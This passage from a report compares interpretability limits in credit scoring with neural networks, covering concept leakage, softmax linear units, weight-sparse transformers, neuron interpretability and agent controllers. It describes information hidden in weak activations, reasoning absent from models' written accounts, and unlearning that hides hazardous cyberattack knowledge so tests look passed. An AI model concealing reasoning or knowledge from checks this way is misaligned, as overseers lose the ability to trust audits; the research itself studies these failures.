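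An outcome test detects only the problems it is designed to detect, and it needs data that lenders may lack, such as applicants' race or how refused applicants would have repaid. Correcting a problem can also make a model's predictions worse. Medina-Olivares and colleagues trained findr to narrow the gap in scores between borrowers aged 25 or under and older ones. On a set of vehicle loans, a strong version of this correction cut the AUC from 0.641 to 0.513, barely better than guessing.

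The legal basis for testing for gaps between groups is also shifting in the United States. FinRegLab's April framework does not cover fair lending in depth because federal regulators were amending the rules. Cobalt Intelligence's *Massachusetts Took $2.5M Over AI Underwriting*, a vendor's newsletter, reports that the legal theory behind a state settlement with the student lender Earnest was removed from federal law on 21 July. The theory was apparently disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test and document its models, so states can still require some of this work.

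Even a perfect outcome test would not help the woman with two employers, because one person's missorted wages hardly affect an average. She needs disclosure across the pipeline. Trade secrets matter most here, because the vendor must reveal something about every score it sells. The case-by-case review that the European court requires protects secrets but is slow for someone who wants a loan this month. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau holds that proprietary models do not relieve lenders of their disclosure duties, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026). A lender would therefore have to secure the information in its contract with the vendor.

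Passing attributions between firms would be the costly part of disclosure, and the attributions can be wrong or depend on the choice of baseline. But most of what the applicant needs isn't secret. If the notice listed income variation as a reason and linked to her payments, each with the label the software gave it, she could see that one employer's wages had been labelled as transfers. The vendor would reveal how it sorted her payments, but not how its formula weighs them.

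## Interpretability constraints on advanced AI

A lender that wanted to use a neural network without putting unreadable embeddings into its scorecard could train the network to output named quantities instead, such as the chance that an applicant's income is stable or the chance that they pay their rent on time, estimated from a year of bank transactions. Every line of the scorecard would then have a plain name, though the number on it might include information that the name doesn't describe. Researchers have studied this problem in neural networks, mostly with images and text rather than loans. Unlike people who study lenders, they can train the same network with and without a constraint and see what changes.

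### Named concepts that carry other information

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. First, a neural network called the concept predictor estimates whether each of a list of named concepts is present in the input. Then a label predictor, often a simple one, makes the decision from those estimates alone. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates this with an animal classifier. For one picture, the concept predictor estimates a probability of 0.9 for "carnivore", 0.9 for "two-legged" and 0.8 for "claws", and the label predictor outputs "T-Rex". A person who sees that the animal has four legs sets "two-legged" to 0, and the output changes to "cat".

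Designers can give the label predictor either a yes or no for each concept (a hard concept) or a probability (a soft concept). Soft concepts usually give more accurate decisions, partly because of leakage, in which the probabilities also carry information that the named concepts don't contain.

Havasi and colleagues explain how it could happen with cats and dogs, which both have fur and tails. With invented numbers, suppose the concept predictor gives cats 0.97 for fur and 0.95 for a tail, and gives dogs the reverse. Both concepts are right for every animal, and rounding them to yes or no would make cats and dogs look identical. But the label predictor could use

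$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{cat}}}{1-p_{\text{cat}}} = 100\,(\text{fur} - \text{tail}).$$

The log-odds are then 2 for a cat and −2 for a dog, so the model gives the right animal a probability of 88 per cent. The final layer has only two inputs, both with familiar names, but the way it uses them makes no sense. If a person confirms that a dog in a picture has fur, raising that concept from 0.95 to 1, the model gives a 95 per cent probability that the dog is a cat.

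Training both stages together encourages this because the developer rewards the model for predicting both the concepts and the label. Lowering the score for "fur" from 0.97 to 0.95 barely worsens the concept prediction but greatly improves the label prediction. Earlier researchers had therefore suggested training the concept predictor first, without any information about the label.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a network's estimate of a concept can carry information beyond the concept itself. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network to estimate the probability that each remaining digit was a four and the probability that it was a five. A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. Because none of the digits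 was a four or a five, the true answers would have allowed it to do no better than a coin toss, yet it was right 69 per cent of the time. The probabilities also reflected how much each image resembled a four or a five. A digit that looks slightly like a four gets a slightly higher probability, which helps to identify the digit.

In another of their tests, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had named concepts for only two of them. The true signs of those two determine the label in half the cases, and guessing the rest gives an AUC of 0.875. When both stages were trained together, the model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept estimates contained information about the third quantity and could predict that quantity's sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

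Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding a spare, unnamed slot for the missing concept, but the missing information did not reliably end up there. They tried forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. They doubt that even hard concepts fully solve the problem, because a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal about the data. Similarly, small trees entered one by one into a logistic regression can reproduce a black box.

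Havasi and colleagues are more optimistic about hard concepts, and trace their poor accuracy to two gaps. If the concept predictor estimates each concept separately, it can't take into account that an animal with fur won't have scales, so they have it predict the concepts one after another. The list of concepts may also leave out something the label depends on, so they add a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no concepts that the network learns for itself. With both changes, hard models predicted about as well as leaky soft ones.

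The side channel does not make the extra information readable, but it puts that information in a known place, where a user can measure it or leave it out. The completeness score measures how much of the relevant information the named concepts contain:

$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}.$$

Here $y$ is the label, $c$ is the named concepts, $x$ is the raw input, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. In the test with the missing third quantity, the score would be about 0.5, because the two named concepts determine the label in half the cases and leave it at even odds in the rest. findr's readable share serves a similar purpose for credit models.

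### Measuring the leak

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make a model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it recognise men. The paper tests for leakage by training two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts and one from the model's estimates of them. If the estimates predict the label better than the true concepts do, they must contain information beyond those concepts.

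Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the extra information directly. Their measure followed the expected trends, but they tested it mainly on artificial data, and its stability depended on which classifier they used for the estimate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a distinction from information theory to explain the problem. A concept estimate is sufficient if it contains everything about the concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. An accurate estimate can be sufficient without being minimal, so its accuracy is no evidence that it excludes other information.

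A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, a design that represents each concept by a whole list of numbers scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. An auditor who looked only for leaks in the concepts would give the best mark to the model that had gone round them. (These scores come from one training run of each design.)

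Researchers also disagree about how much leakage matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts side channels as a route for leakage, but rejects the view that designers must remove all of it. One reason to agree is that a model restricted to its named concepts can lose a lot of accuracy. Leakage may be acceptable in a bird classifier, but in lending it could make a reason code false. For example, an applicant could lose points on "stable income" because of something in their transactions unrelated to income. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), on how to reduce leakage, came from J.P. Morgan's research laboratory, though it is not evidence that the bank uses such models to lend.

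### Softmax linear units

A concept bottleneck covers only concepts that somebody has named. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried a constraint that did not require naming concepts first. Much of the computation in a language model happens in layers of neurons, units that each output one number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over many neurons and lets the concepts overlap.

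Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this by changing the formula that turns the neurons' inputs into outputs:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \times \text{softmax}(x).$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. Softmax turns a list into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest entries. In a layer of four neurons, a concept represented by one neuron, with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), comes out almost unchanged at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A concept spread over all four, with inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), shrinks to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). Training should therefore favour concepts represented by single neurons.

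To test this, some of the researchers read the text that most activated each neuron, without knowing which kind of model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent.

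Models that used the new formula on its own performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers removed this performance loss by adding a step called LayerNorm, which subtracts the average from a layer's outputs and rescales them to a standard spread.

But LayerNorm also undoes the shrinking. It turns the outputs for the two example concepts into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which are equally large overall. This restores the spread-out concept to full strength, but only after the point where the evaluators measured the neurons. Elhage and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm probably allowed concepts to be "smuggled through" in small activations. Someone who looked only at the earlier point could wrongly believe they understood everything in the layer.

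As further evidence, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when they described body parts. After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more often responses to something unrelated. The researcher knew which examples were which, so this check could be biased.

This comes closer to testing displacement than any available evidence from lending. The same team trained matched models with and without the constraint, and performance recovered when the network regained a way to use spread-out concepts. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is still circumstantial. They originally added LayerNorm because they thought it might improve training, and better training alone may explain some of the recovery.

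They still considered the new formula an improvement, because they could now understand many neurons that they couldn't before. They later became more pessimistic about their measure, since a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active. A designer who optimises for readable strong activations may get them without making the neuron any easier to understand overall.

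### A limit on the whole network

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and limited the number of nonzero weights in almost every part of them. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained. The limit also covered the table that turns tokens into numbers, so there was no unrestricted layer for the complexity to move into.

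They then looked for the circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the smallest set of units that can still do the task when the others are frozen at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this has 12 units and nine connections. An early neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention heads are components that copy information between positions in a text. One later in the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end, where the model outputs the matching mark.

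Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict mistakes. One model decides whether a list sits inside another list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. They realised that a long enough list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations of credit models have been shown to predict errors in this way.

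Making these networks readable required more computing power but did not obviously move the complexity elsewhere, as one would expect when a limit covers both the features and the final model. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The researchers also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and some concepts were still spread over several units.

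*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are meaningful on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple maps to translate between them. When they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type of mark. This could eventually help people understand capable models without rebuilding them. But the sparse model would then be a copy used to explain the original, as BBVA's decision trees were, and it could be inaccurate.

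### Neurons that may have been readable all along

Some recent research suggests that ordinary networks need less help than these projects assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. (These are separate networks that researchers train to re-express a model's activity as a longer list of concepts.)

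*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata published in October 2026, goes further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early examples that persuaded many researchers of superposition, but now thinks they were misread. In a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

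Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron seems to mix computing and religion when judged by what activates it, but it adds the name "John" in both cases, once for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that a single fact is usually spread over many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to it.

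If Cammarata is right, the networks of 2022 may have been more interpretable than Elhage and colleagues believed. Evaluators could interpret 35 per cent of neurons then and can interpret 90 per cent now, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the models, the tools and the time spent on each neuron differ.

It is also unclear how much the weak activations matter. Cammarata thinks they mostly reflect related material, such as steam engines for a neuron about the Titanic. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in another Qwen model, and its loss (a measure of prediction error) rose by 2.9 per cent. That may be a bigger effect than it sounds, because in Elhage and colleagues' models, changing the size by 5 per cent changed the loss by about 0.01, from a total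 loss of between 1.6 and 3. If the same scale applied here, a 2.9 per cent rise would be like making the model a fifth to a third smaller.

Tigges and colleagues also wrote short descriptions of neurons and tested whether a second model could use the descriptions to predict when each neuron would be active. The model was 95 per cent accurate at picking out passages that activate a neuron, but the alternatives were random text, which makes the test fairly easy. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

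A plausible description is weak evidence by itself. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that several common methods also produce convincing explanations for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish.) They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. Tigges and colleagues do compare neurons with random directions in the network. The new results also come from models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the results hold for those laboratories' own designs.

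A network might be unreadable even if each of its neurons were readable, because it may use too many of them for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The increase was smaller in other families, at 1.4 times for Granite and about six times for Qwen3.

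In Lipton's terms, such a model could be decomposable without being simulatable. A person could look up any one of the 286,000 neurons, as an applicant could look up any one of 1,024 scorecards, but could not work through all of them to calculate the model's next word. Elhage and colleagues had warned that interpreting every neuron would not make the model as a whole understandable without some way to summarise it.

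### Agents with a simple controller

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal. The program that runs it, the controller, can be very short. An invented one might work like this:

1. Give the language model the task and a record of everything done so far.
2. Ask it for the next action.
3. If the action is a web search, run it. If it is a job for another agent, pass it on.
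4. If the action would cost more than $100, ask a person first.
5. Repeat until the model reports that the task is finished.

Anyone can follow these five lines, but almost everything the agent does depends on what the second line returns. The composition argument applies directly, with the controller as the simple final stage. A rule that required a readable controller would still allow that controller to call any language model.

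The other parts of the agent correspond to stages of a credit pipeline. A search tool works like a filter. If it returns ten documents out of ten thousand, the agent may describe those ten clearly and sensibly, even though leaving out the others was the more important choice. Another firm's agent is like a vendor score, because the controller receives its answer without the calculation behind it. A controller that sends easy tasks to one model and hard ones to another is segmenting them, and someone would need to know how it tells them apart.

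A simplicity rule for agents would therefore have to cover every model the controller can call, including those behind other firms' agents. It would also have to cover the search tools, the task-routing rules, and the stored instructions and notes that change the agent's behaviour without changing its code. Somebody would have to check again whenever a supplier updated a model, even if the controller stayed the same.

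A rule that broad would probably ban the agent, since no capable language model is simple enough for a person to work through. If the rule exempted language models, it would have little left to regulate. A better target is what the agent can do, which line 4 limits without requiring anyone to understand how the agent decides. A regulator could combine such limits with a record of every call to a model or tool, including its inputs and outputs. The OCC's November framework takes a similar approach, rating risk by factors such as a system's autonomy rather than its technical sophistication.

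Neither that framework nor the EU's AI Act requires an agent or its components to be simple. It is unclear whether any other law or formal proposal does. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, several AI systems can count as one. This principle would suit agents well, but it too concerns which duties apply and doesn't limit how complicated a system may be.

Requiring agents to write out their reasoning in plain language would help people follow what they do, but would not make the underlying calculation simple. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that language models have a limited set of internal representations that they can report on and reason with, while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically. They also found internal reasoning that did not appear in the model's output,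 so a written account can be clear and still leave out something that affected the result.

### Where credit is a poor guide

In credit, complexity usually moves because somebody builds flags or buys a score. In a neural network, training can move it without anyone choosing or even knowing. Nobody at Anthropic designed a hiding place for spread-out concepts, and nobody told Mahinpei and colleagues' model to store a missing quantity in two others. The closest financial example is the car insurer whose charge for engine power rises automatically when it refits its formula without sex as a variable. A regulator would therefore have to rely on tests for neural networks, because looking for intent is of little use.

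Such tests need to look beyond the behaviour the developer trained for. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of them lowered the model's score on questions about the subject but appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a low score alone does not show that the knowledge is gone.

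Language models also differ from credit models in their inputs. A credit regulator could in principle require a model to use only values copied from an applicant's file, because the file is a table with fixed columns. A language model receives text of varying length on any subject, and an earlier stage has to turn that text into numbers before any final stage can use it. It therefore has no equivalent of the plain scorecard, with its short list of meaningful inputs, for a regulator to fall back on. Measures of complexity that swap one input at a time are also hard to apply, because the thousandth word of one request does not correspond to the thousandth word of another.

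The most important difference between credit scoring and advanced AI is how much performance is lost by requiring a simple model. On Blattner and colleagues' credit files, a plain logistic regression did almost as well as boosted trees, so a lender that had to give up the trees would lose little, provided it kept good features. Under a rule that covered the whole pipeline, lenders could therefore replace a complicated system with a simpler one that does nearly the same job. No simple model comes close to the ability of a leading language model, and the sparse networks that come closest to being readable need at least 100 times more computing than ordinary networks of the same ability. Applying the same rule to advanced AI would mean giving up most of what the system can do, so the rule's supporters would have to argue that the danger justifies the loss.
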